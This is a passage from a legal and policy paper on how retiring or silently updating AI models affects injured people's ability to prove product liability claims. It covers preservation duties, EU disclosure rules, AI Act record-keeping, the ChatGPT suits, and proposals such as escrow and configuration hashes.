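Ku and Siddiqui discuss 22 model retirements at three providers, using data Siddiqui had collected earlier. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, with a range of 4 to 40 months. Seventeen of the 22 models lasted less than two years, so even if someone were injured on launch day, the model would usually be retired before a two-year time limit for suing expired.

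The EU's 2024 directive gives victims three years to sue. Someone injured halfway through a model's 16-month life would have about eight months to test it. For at least 28 months after that, they could still sue but could no longer use the public service to gather evidence.

The sample is small, and the release dates may differ from the dates on which each service first offered the model. The developer may still hold the weights, or a host may still offer the model. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own services on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud set later dates. An expert can use the extra time to test the model, although the host may run it with different filters.

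### What outsiders can find out about a version

A claimant who cannot test a model might hope to rely on the safety evaluations its developer published. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can connect such evaluations to the models people use. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about a developer's version names, change logs, retirement policy, evaluations and openness to outside testing. One person scored nine developers from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence behind the scores.

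The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8. A claimant can learn more from the individual answers than from the totals.

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Put versions or dates in API model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Allow outsiders to benchmark the model | 3 of 9 |
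| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact snapshot they evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Let an outsider match a served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Disclose which snapshot runs the consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

OpenAI published safety results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while its API customers could call "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Outsiders could not tell which dated snapshot had produced the results. Only Anthropic named the snapshot it had evaluated, but some of its figures were the highest scores across several internal versions.

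The Scorecard measures only what companies disclose, and a court can order a developer to produce internal release records. The results therefore matter most before a court does so, when a claimant is still gathering enough evidence to bring a case. The terms of service at six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or could be read to restrict it, so an expert who tests a model before a suit may be breaching the contract.

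Hosts can make their models easier to identify. Replicate, for example, gives each deployment an identifier computed from its contents and keeps old versions callable. An expert who recorded the identifier could later confirm that the service was running the same files.

### Testing the replacement instead

If version A is gone, an expert who tests its replacement may get different decisions from those version A would have made. Ku and Siddiqui compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, which the host Groq recommends as its replacement, on 50 cases that each called for a decision to approve or decline. The two models disagreed on 19 of the 50 cases (38%), and in 18 of those the new model declined where the old one had approved.

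The paper calls this a descriptive reanalysis, not a controlled experiment. Siddiqui had already collected the answers for another purpose, and Ku paired them afterwards. Some of the reversals may come from differences in the models' settings. Llama could write up to 120 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, while GPT-OSS could write up to 900 and had a setting for how much to reason. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate runs from 26% to 52%. A second replacement path gave 32 reversals, but its older model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so nearly every reversal had to be away from approval.

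The results still show that an expert cannot assume that a replacement behaves like the old model. In the worked example, that assumption would hurt the claimants. Suppose again that version A's errors all concern a few medicines, so that 120 questions about them would very probably reveal one. Version B makes the same error a tenth as often, so the same test would have only a 26% chance of revealing it. The developer could then present a test that found no errors as evidence that its assistant was safe.

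### Why the original weights may answer differently

Even if the developer kept version A's weights, running the model again may not reproduce the answer that claimant 2 received. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but small rounding differences between computers, or between groups of requests processed together, can still change the choice. Ku and Siddiqui report on two pairs of models, with each model answering the 50 cases three times at temperature zero. In each pair, the decision varied in 2 of 100 combinations of model and case, while the wording of the explanation varied in 40 for one pair and 24 for the other.

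Differences in the surrounding system can matter more. Even if the developer had kept the weights, an expert rebuilding the assistant of 20 June 2027 would also need the system prompt, filters, routing rules and drug label that it used that day, along with anything it had stored about the user.

An expert does not need to reproduce the identical answer, because the saved conversation proves what the assistant answered. The tests only have to show how often the configuration makes that kind of mistake. If version A gives the wrong dose 5% of the time when asked claimant 2's exact question, about 60 repetitions would have a 95% chance of producing the wrong dose at least once.

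American courts already accept this sort of proof for ordinary products. In *Schmid v. Milwaukee Electric Tool* (1994), a federal appeals court allowed a design claim to proceed even though the claimant's expert had partly dismantled the circular saw that caused the injury. One reason was that the manufacturer could inspect other saws of the same design. Users of a model snapshot likewise all get the same design, but the developer of a hosted model usually holds every copy.

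Section 3 of the Third Restatement can help when nobody can examine the product. It lets a jury infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. This works when a new toaster catches fire, but it is less helpful when a language model gives one wrong dose, because the developer will argue that even a well-designed model sometimes makes mistakes.

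### The suits over GPT-4o

The coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) show how these problems arise in litigation. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits on 3 February (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026), and the group had grown to 33 by 1 December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The suits share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing claimants.

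The claimants rely mainly on strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. Their petition for coordination alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate testing or warnings and designed it in ways that fostered psychological dependency. The features they criticise include its memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms and heightened tendency to agree with users. OpenAI answers, as in its Florida cases, that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

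The published rulings have organised the litigation but have not decided who is right. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, approved a leadership team for the claimants' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant.

The petition argued for coordination partly because the cases involve the "same AI product (and even version)". The cases may all involve GPT-4o by name, but a person harmed in March 2025 and another harmed in July may have used different snapshots. The sycophantic update was released and withdrawn between those dates. The memory feature is part of the system around the model, so an expert could not test its effect with the weights alone.

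The newer suits go beyond GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, including one by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to the complaint, he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so he was presumably talking to a later model. The family will have to show that this model was defective too, and cannot rely only on evidence about GPT-4o.

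No public order or agreement appears to require OpenAI to keep GPT-4o's weights. Judge Murphy's order paused the twelve suits and barred motions about evidence until a new judge took over, and OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT ten days later. This made it hard for the claimants to ask those courts for a preservation order when they most needed one. Their experts can still test two 2024 snapshots through the API until January 2027, but not the later versions that most ChatGPT users had.

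Chat logs are easier to obtain than the retired model. In a related suit, a woman alleged that GPT-4o had fuelled the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Within days, a judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of the man's chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Chat logs can show that the model encouraged a delusion, but the claimants would need the model itself or OpenAI's tests of it to show that a safer design would have answered differently.

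### Preservation duties in American courts

In the United States, a party must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. When Futurism reported GPT-4o's coming retirement, several wrongful death suits over the model were already pending, so OpenAI could not claim that litigation was unforeseeable. The duty would cover the stored weights and the records needed to run them as they ran at the time of the alleged harms, but OpenAI could still withdraw the model from users.

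Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal judge can do when a party loses electronically stored information. The rule applies only if the party should have kept the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it through further requests for evidence. The remedy then depends on the party's state of mind:

- If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear how the loss happened.
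- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge may tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable, or may even decide the case against that party. The first of these is an adverse inference.

Carelessness alone is therefore not enough for an adverse inference. A developer that deletes old weights on a fixed schedule, and forgets to stop when it is sued, has probably breached its duty to preserve evidence, but the claimant would have trouble proving intent. Intent would be easier to prove if the developer had deleted version A early while keeping older, less controversial models.

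The outcome will often depend on the requirement that the lost information be irreplaceable. If the June tests survive, the developer can argue that they show the error as well as the weights would. That argument is persuasive for errors the tests covered, but not for a new question, such as whether a simple filter would have caught claimant 2's wrong dose.

The start of the duty is harder to determine if nobody has complained yet. If 1 wrong answer in 100 leads to an injury, as assumed earlier, version A had injured about 61 people by 1 July 2027, and it would be surprising if none of them sued. The developer would reply that a calculation about unknown people is not a dispute. Courts generally require more than a theoretical possibility of litigation, but a company that knows its product is injuring people faces much more than that. If the duty began only with a complaint, a developer that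 hid its discovery and deleted the weights before anyone connected an illness to the assistant would be better off than one that warned its users and received complaints.

The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California state court, where a state statute generally protects companies that lose electronic information through the routine, good-faith operation of their systems. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a school's video system had automatically erased footage relevant to an alleged assault on a pupil. The appeals court held that the protection does not apply once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely, not merely possible. Plaintiffs could make the same objection to an automatic schedule for deleting model weights.

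Different rules can apply to the same model at the same time. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself, one suit against OpenAI went to the California state courts and another to a federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. A developer facing suits in several courts would be wise to preserve its models under the strictest rules that could apply.

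A claimant can ask a judge to order the other side to preserve particular data. In May 2025, a federal court in New York hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat output that it would otherwise have deleted (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). Federal Rule 34 lets a party test or sample the other side's electronic information. Under this rule, a judge could let an expert run version A on the developer's computers, with an order protecting the weights as a trade secret.

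### Tesla's missing crash data

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants wanted the Tesla's record of what its cameras detected and what Autopilot did.

The car had sent this file to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the claimants it did not have the file. An expert for the claimants recovered data from the car's computer, including evidence of the upload, and Tesla then found the file on its servers. The company said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

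The claimants did not need a remedy for lost data because the file turned up. But they found it only because the car had kept traces that someone outside Tesla could examine. A patient's phone shows the text of a chatbot's answer but has no trace of the snapshot, the system prompt or the filters. If a developer mistakenly reports that it has no record of which version answered on 20 June, claimant 2 has nothing like the car's computer to prove otherwise.

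Claimant 4 is in a better position because the pharmacy chain has its own records of which snapshot its app called. The chain also has a reason to produce them, since they may help it pass the cost on to the developer.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

In many EU countries, parties to a lawsuit have much less access to each other's documents than in the United States. Article 9 of the EU's 2024 directive therefore requires that courts be able to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal" once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Under the recitals, a defendant may also have to compile the information it holds into a new document, so a claimant could ask for a list of every version behind the assistant's alias, with dates,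 even if the developer had never written one.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link with the claimant, but several presumptions make it lighter.

| When a court must presume | What it presumes | Version A's dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires | The product was defective | Applies if the developer withholds the June tests |
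| The product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | Depends on which rules apply to the assistant |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective | Uncertain, since a wrong dose looks like a right one |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Applies to an overdose after advice to take too much |
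| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The most useful rule once the weights are gone |

A gap remains if the developer has deleted version A. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive does not create a general duty to keep evidence for future claimants. A developer could truthfully answer that it no longer has the weights, and a court might decide that the developer had not failed to disclose anything. National rules on destroying evidence would then determine whether the deletion counts against the developer.

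The last presumption in the table fills much of that gap. The recitals give machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof excessively difficult. A claimant does not have to explain how the system works but must still show that a defect is likely. A saved answer with a wrong dose, together with similar answers from other users, might be enough. The developer could object that a handful of mistakes among 12.2 million answers shows only that no model is perfect. That objection would be stronger if the claimant had searched for mistakes and could not say how many correct answers there were.

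The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, often most easily by running the old version. The EU rules therefore give developers a reason to keep the weights even without an explicit duty to do so. In the United States, the burden usually stays with the claimant, so a missing model tends to help the developer unless the claimant can prove intent.

### When the maker is known but the version is not

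American courts have long dealt with people who could not identify the product that injured them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. Several other states have refused to follow the decision.

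A chatbot user usually has the opposite problem, because the name on the screen identifies the maker but not the snapshot. If every snapshot that could have answered had the same defect, it doesn't matter which one answered, because the same company is responsible. For example, a claimant alleging that ChatGPT lacked age checks throughout 2025 does not need to know which version of GPT-4o was running. In the EU, a claimant can also argue that the product is the assistant, not the snapshot.

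The version matters when only some snapshots had the fault, when the claim depends on what the developer knew at the time, when a different law applies to an older model, or when a host altered the model.

Sometimes the error rates can show which version probably produced an answer. Suppose a patient has a printed answer with a wrong dose and knows only that it was produced between 15 June and 15 July 2027. If the patient was an adult, there is about a 91% chance that the answer came from version A, which made the old error ten times as often as version B. If the patient was a child, there is about a 66% chance that it came from version B. Both figures exceed the usual civil standard of more likely than not, but some judges are reluctant to base liability on statistics alone. They would also expect the developer to check its records, which could settle the question.

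The closest parallel to *Sindell* would be an app that sends questions to models from several developers and keeps no record of which one produced each answer. Market shares would be a poor basis for dividing liability, because DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it, while models from different developers might give different answers about a dose, only some of them correct. The injured person would do better to sue the company behind the app, which chose the models and could have recorded which one it used.

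### The four suits in March 2029

Suppose the developer deleted version A's weights on 1 August 2028 under a standing schedule, six months after retiring it. Claimant 2's lawyer wrote to the developer in May 2028, and the other three claimants first complained in March 2029.

| Claimant | How to identify the version | Main evidence of the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The date, since the assistant used only version A before 1 July 2027 | The June tests |
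| 2 | The date, as for claimant 1 | The June tests, which also prove 19 days' knowledge |
| 3 | The date, once the developer discloses the silent switch | Tests of version B on children's doses, if any exist |
| 4 | The identifier in the pharmacy app's software | The June tests |

For claimants 1, 2 and 4, the June tests are more valuable than the weights, because the developer measured the error that injured them. Claimant 1 can also use the tests to show how version A behaved in April, since its weights had not changed by June. If the developer produces the tests, a federal judge would probably see little need to do anything about the deleted model.

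If the developer had lost the tests too, Claimant 2 would have the best argument for a remedy under Rule 37(e), because the developer deleted the weights three months after receiving the lawyer's letter. A judge could let the jury hear about the deletion and could order an adverse inference if the evidence showed intent. Claimants 1 and 4 would argue that the same letter gave the developer reason to expect suits over version A, but a court might not let them rely on a warning about someone else's claim.

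The claimants' lawyers could still look for other users' saved answers. If they collected 100 answers about dosing in general, they would have only a 5% chance of finding another error. But each claimant knows which medicine the wrong answer concerned, so the lawyers could look for answers about those medicines. Version A was wrong about them 1 time in 40, so 100 answers would give a 92% chance of finding another error. In the EU, a few more errors of the same kind could help show that a defect was likely.

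Claimant 3 has the hardest case because the developer never tested children's doses separately. Version B may well be gone too, since a model launched in July 2027 with the median lifespan would have been retired in November 2028. Version B got about 1 in 1,000 answers about children wrong in the new way, so 100 saved answers would have less than a 10% chance of including another example. With the weights, the expert could run the test of 3,000 children's questions that the developer skipped. A preservation letter would help claimant 3 more than anyone else, and the lawyer should send it as soon as the family suspects the assistant. It should ask the developer to keep whatever was answering questions on 10 July 2027, because the family does not know that version B exists.

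## What records and version controls developers must keep

A preservation letter helps a claimant only if the developer still has the records when it arrives. In American courts, the duty to keep evidence normally starts when a company expects a lawsuit, and by then it may have changed or retired the model. Several newer laws instead require developers to keep records for fixed periods, usually starting on the day of release. These laws mainly serve regulators, and none of them requires a developer to keep an old model in working order.

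### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, the large models behind most chatbots. The dates in the table include the changes that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made in July.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they keep | How long | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 11 and 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, quality management records, approvals | 10 years after release | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
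| Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months | Same dates |
| Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | A plan for monitoring the system after release | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation | In practice, same dates |
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Up-to-date documentation, including test results | No period stated | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
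| Code of Practice, Measure 1.1 | Companies that signed it | Earlier versions of that documentation | 10 years after release | On signing, from August 2025 |

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, a provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV says this documentation must include the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, dated and signed test reports, and the relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life. An expert could use these documents to see what the provider changed on a given date, such as 1 July 2027, and what it had tested.

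The EU AI Act's logging rule, *Article 12*, is vaguer. It requires systems to record events that help identify dangers and substantial modifications, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where the log must show when each use began and ended. The Act therefore never expressly requires other systems' logs to name the snapshot that was running. However, a provider could hardly trace a substantial modification without that information, so there is a good argument that the duty includes it.

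Providers can also delete logs long before a victim sues. *Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A provider that kept logs for only six months could, in January 2028, delete the record of an answer given on 10 July 2027, but a person injured by that answer in the EU could sue until at least July 2030.

The ten-year rule in Article 18 of the EU AI Act covers only documents, as Ku and Siddiqui point out, so a provider can comply with it and still delete the weights. Nobody could recreate version A's exact weights from a description of how the developer trained it, the way a workshop could build another lawnmower from the maker's drawings. The article requires the provider to keep the documents available to national authorities but not to injured people, who would need a court to order disclosure. It also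 requires member states to decide how the documents will stay available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes down.

The high-risk rules would have come too late for version A. A dosing assistant would probably count as high-risk only if it were a medical device, and the high-risk duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, six months after version A's retirement. The Act covers a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The EU's separate medical device rules already require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, but a developer that presents its product as a general chatbot may avoid both sets of rules.

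#### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models already apply, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it trained and tested its model and give the documents on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The article sets no retention period, but a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years.

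The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act also requires companies that sign it to update their documentation when they update a model and to keep the earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal, which for version A would have extended the period from 1 March 2037 to 1 February 2038. Most claims over version A would expire on 1 March 2037, so the difference matters mainly to people whose injuries take longer than ten years to appear.

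The Code's documentation form has fields for versioned model names and, where available, evidence that the model is authentic. That evidence can be a hash (a short code computed from a file) if the company distributes the files, or a web address if it hosts the model. An address does not identify the files behind it, so the form provides the least information about hosted models, which developers can change most easily. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain this documentation measure.

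The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a power that resembles a preservation order. Under the new Article 75a, it may require a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. "Data" could plausibly include model weights. The power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, but not systems related to the regulated products in Annex I, such as a dosing assistant approved as a medical device. The Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so an injured person would still need a court order to get the records, but the developer would have kept them.

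### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report that includes the release date when they deploy a new model of that size or a "substantially modified" version of one. If they black out parts of a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, they must keep the full text for five years. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

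The transparency report could help claimant 3. If version B were a substantially modified frontier model, the developer would have to publish a report by 1 July, so the switch could not be entirely silent. But the law does not define "substantially modified", and the developer could argue that the term does not cover retraining a model to fix its dosing answers. The safety frameworks concern catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the law would not require the developer to keep its dosing tests.

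New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Large developers would have had to keep test records, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterwards. That period would have suited liability claims, because a model can injure someone on its last day of service. Later amendments replaced most of the text with rules close to California's. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

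Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors cannot check a year's conduct without records, so the audits may improve record-keeping even where the law sets no retention period.

### Updates approved in advance

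In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, a federal statute has let the agency approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the agency's original framework as having two parts, a list of the kinds of change the manufacturer expects to make and a protocol for making them safely. The agency's current guidance adds an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan can release the planned updates without a new application.

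Suppose the developer of the dosing assistant had such a plan, one that barred any new version that made more dosing errors than the old one for adults or for children. Version B would have passed for adults. To have an 80% chance of showing that it did worse for children, the developer would have needed about 40,000 questions about children, which the assistant receives in four days. If software compared the two versions' answers, a pharmacist would have to check only the 60 or so cases where the doses differed.

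Such a plan also makes the manufacturer write down its standard before it knows the result, so claimant 3 could measure the developer's conduct against that standard. But a plan may protect the developer too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law liability claims over devices that pass the FDA's strictest review. Most chatbots never go through FDA review, and the agency would struggle to examine plans for models that developers replace every few months. A developer could still adopt such a plan voluntarily and have an outside auditor check that it was followed.

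### What developers do voluntarily

Developers usually announce retirements in advance. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI promises six months. This period is often the last chance for outsiders to test a model. The pharmacy chain could use it to run several thousand dosing questions through version A and save the answers as evidence, in case it later had to divide the cost of a claim with the developer.

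Some developers also let customers pin a snapshot, but its name may not show when it was released. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic has used fixed identifiers without dates since its Claude 4.6 generation, so customers need a separate record of each release date. A name that looks fixed may also lead to a different model. According to Groq's release notes, requests for some older Llama models automatically go to newer ones. Even when a service returns an exact identifier with each answer, outsiders have to trust that the company ran the matching weights, system prompt and filters.

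The identifiers that Replicate computes from the deployed files are harder to misuse. They are hashes, so the same file always gives the same identifier, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. If version A's identifier were a hash, an expert could detect whether the developer had changed the files but kept the identifier. A developer could also compute one hash from the whole configuration, including the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules, and publish it without revealing those files. This would make later changes to the files detectable, but it would not prove that the developer's computers actually ran them.

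Anthropic has made the strongest promise about weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, research on older models and the models' possible welfare, but not the need for evidence in lawsuits. An expert could still test a preserved model if a court ordered access. The promise does not cover the system prompts and filters used with each model, and it does not guarantee that the weights will be kept if the company fails.

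### Proposals for stronger duties

#### Six years of records, or an adverse inference

Section 7(f) of the model bill from the Future of Life Institute would require a frontier developer to keep records for at least six years after releasing a model. The records must show how people could control the model, which safety measures protected it and how the developer tested it. They include logs of the model's behaviour, incident reports and the results of tests before and after release. If the developer cannot produce them for the relevant period, the court may draw an adverse inference on any factor the records would have helped to decide.

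Unlike Rule 37(e) of the federal rules, section 7(f) does not require the claimant to prove that the developer meant to hide evidence. If the developer lost its June test results by accident, a judge could still infer that they would have shown inadequate testing. This might not work in federal court, where the developer would argue that Rule 37(e) displaces section 7(f). The committee that drafted the federal rule wrote that it prevents judges from relying on state law for such measures. Claimants would therefore probably prefer to sue in state court.

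Keeping records for six years from release is long enough for the four suits in March 2029, since the developer would have to keep version A's records until March 2033. It may be too short for claims involving children, because many states pause the time limit for suing until a child turns 18. If the child in claimant 3's case was three years old in July 2027, a suit could come as late as 2044.

The bill also gives a dishonest developer an incentive to destroy its worst records. The inference applies to the factors that show a defect, such as the quality of the testing. It does not establish that the developer knew about the error, which the June tests prove and which could lead to punitive damages. Legislators could remove that incentive by letting courts also infer knowledge when a developer deletes records on purpose.

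Section 7(f) does not cover hosts or deployers, so the pharmacy chain would have no duty to record which version its app called. The section also does not require anyone to keep the weights.

#### Triggers for disclosure and re-testing

Laws often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining the term. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific, but regulators would have to set the thresholds.

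| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in which requests the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable change in its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing or tools | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

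The component trigger would catch many changes that leave the weights alone, such as a new filter for dosing questions. The switch from version A to version B is harder to catch because the list of components doesn't include weights. Version B's old and new errors each changed fewer than 1 answer in 2,000, so a general benchmark or a set of fixed prompts could easily miss them. A regulator might treat the switch as a routing change, but a simpler rule would be to log each time an alias switches to a new snapshot, however small the difference.

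Abraham and Bucknall concede that developers may tune their models to the chosen tests and let other behaviour drift. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. They also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith, to overcome the restrictions in many terms of service. This protection could depend on non-commercial intent, which might exclude the paid expert an injured person needs. Lawmakers could add an exception for testing in connection with a claim.

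*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. It would also require new procedures when an update amounts to changing the rule the system applies. A private developer's dossier could use the same headings.

Developers could log every change without overloading users, because nobody has to read the log until something goes wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley's concern about too many notices applies to messages sent to users, which developers could still limit to important changes.

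#### Escrow of retired models

An independent third party could hold a copy of each retired model in escrow. Software customers already use escrow agents, who keep a program's source code and release it if the supplier goes out of business. The deposit for a retired model would need to include the weights, the software that runs them, the system prompt, the filters and the routing rules. If a judge allowed a test, an expert could question the model on the agent's computers and take away only the answers. This would protect the developer's trade secrets, and the claimant would not have to rely on the developer to find the right file. Ku and Siddiqui mention escrow as one way a model could outlast its commercial service, but they instead propose that a company assemble a package of evidence when a model makes an important decision, so that somebody else could check it later.

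An escrow agent could not tell whether the deposited files were the ones customers had used. A configuration hash published at release would help, because the agent could compare it with the hash of the deposit. The agent would also become an attractive target for thieves. Escrow therefore seems most worthwhile for models that companies sell for medical advice or other uses where errors can injure people, and less so for a model that writes marketing text.

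### The cost of keeping records

#### Privacy and stored conversations

The newspapers' copyright suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to preserve conversations without exposing people who have nothing to do with a case. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and the newspapers alleged that OpenAI had since been deleting a significant portion of ChatGPT's output logs (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), order of 16 May 2025). On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the logs it was due to delete. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that her order covered temporary chats and the output of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended in September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

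In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with users' identities removed, holding that the safeguards met the privacy objections, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The date of that filter determined which logs the newspapers could get. Similarly, the date a filter was introduced could determine whether claimant 2's wrong dose was avoidable.

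On 9 July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They argued that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and had concealed stores of already anonymised, searchable chats, which forced them to accept the sample of 20 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes their claim that this emerged only in the second deposition of an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accuse the company of deleting conversations. San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has defended its limits on sharing logs as protection for users' privacy. These are one side's allegations, but they show that a duty to keep records does little good if nobody outside the company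 knows which ones it can search.

A general duty to keep all medical conversations would intrude on privacy much more than anything in the copyright case. At version A's error rate, the developer would store roughly 2,000 private medical questions for every wrong answer. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, except data that a company needs for legal claims. That exception would cover claimant 2's conversation after the lawyer's letter, but probably not everyone's conversations kept in case somebody sues.

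Removing names solves only part of the problem, because a patient with a claim needs to find their own conversation. The developer could attach the configuration's identifier to each answer and let users save both. Claimant 2 would then have proof of which version answered, even if the developer had deleted the chat. The developer's record could be a short list of configurations and dates, with no personal data. Because a saved copy can be forged, the developer could also add a digital signature that lets a court check whether the answer is genuine. People who save nothing would still lose their evidence.

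Weights can also raise privacy problems, since models sometimes memorise personal details from their training data. Regulators have also ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. A law requiring companies to keep weights would need an exception for such orders, or at least a rule letting a court arrange tests before the deletion.

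#### Theft and expense

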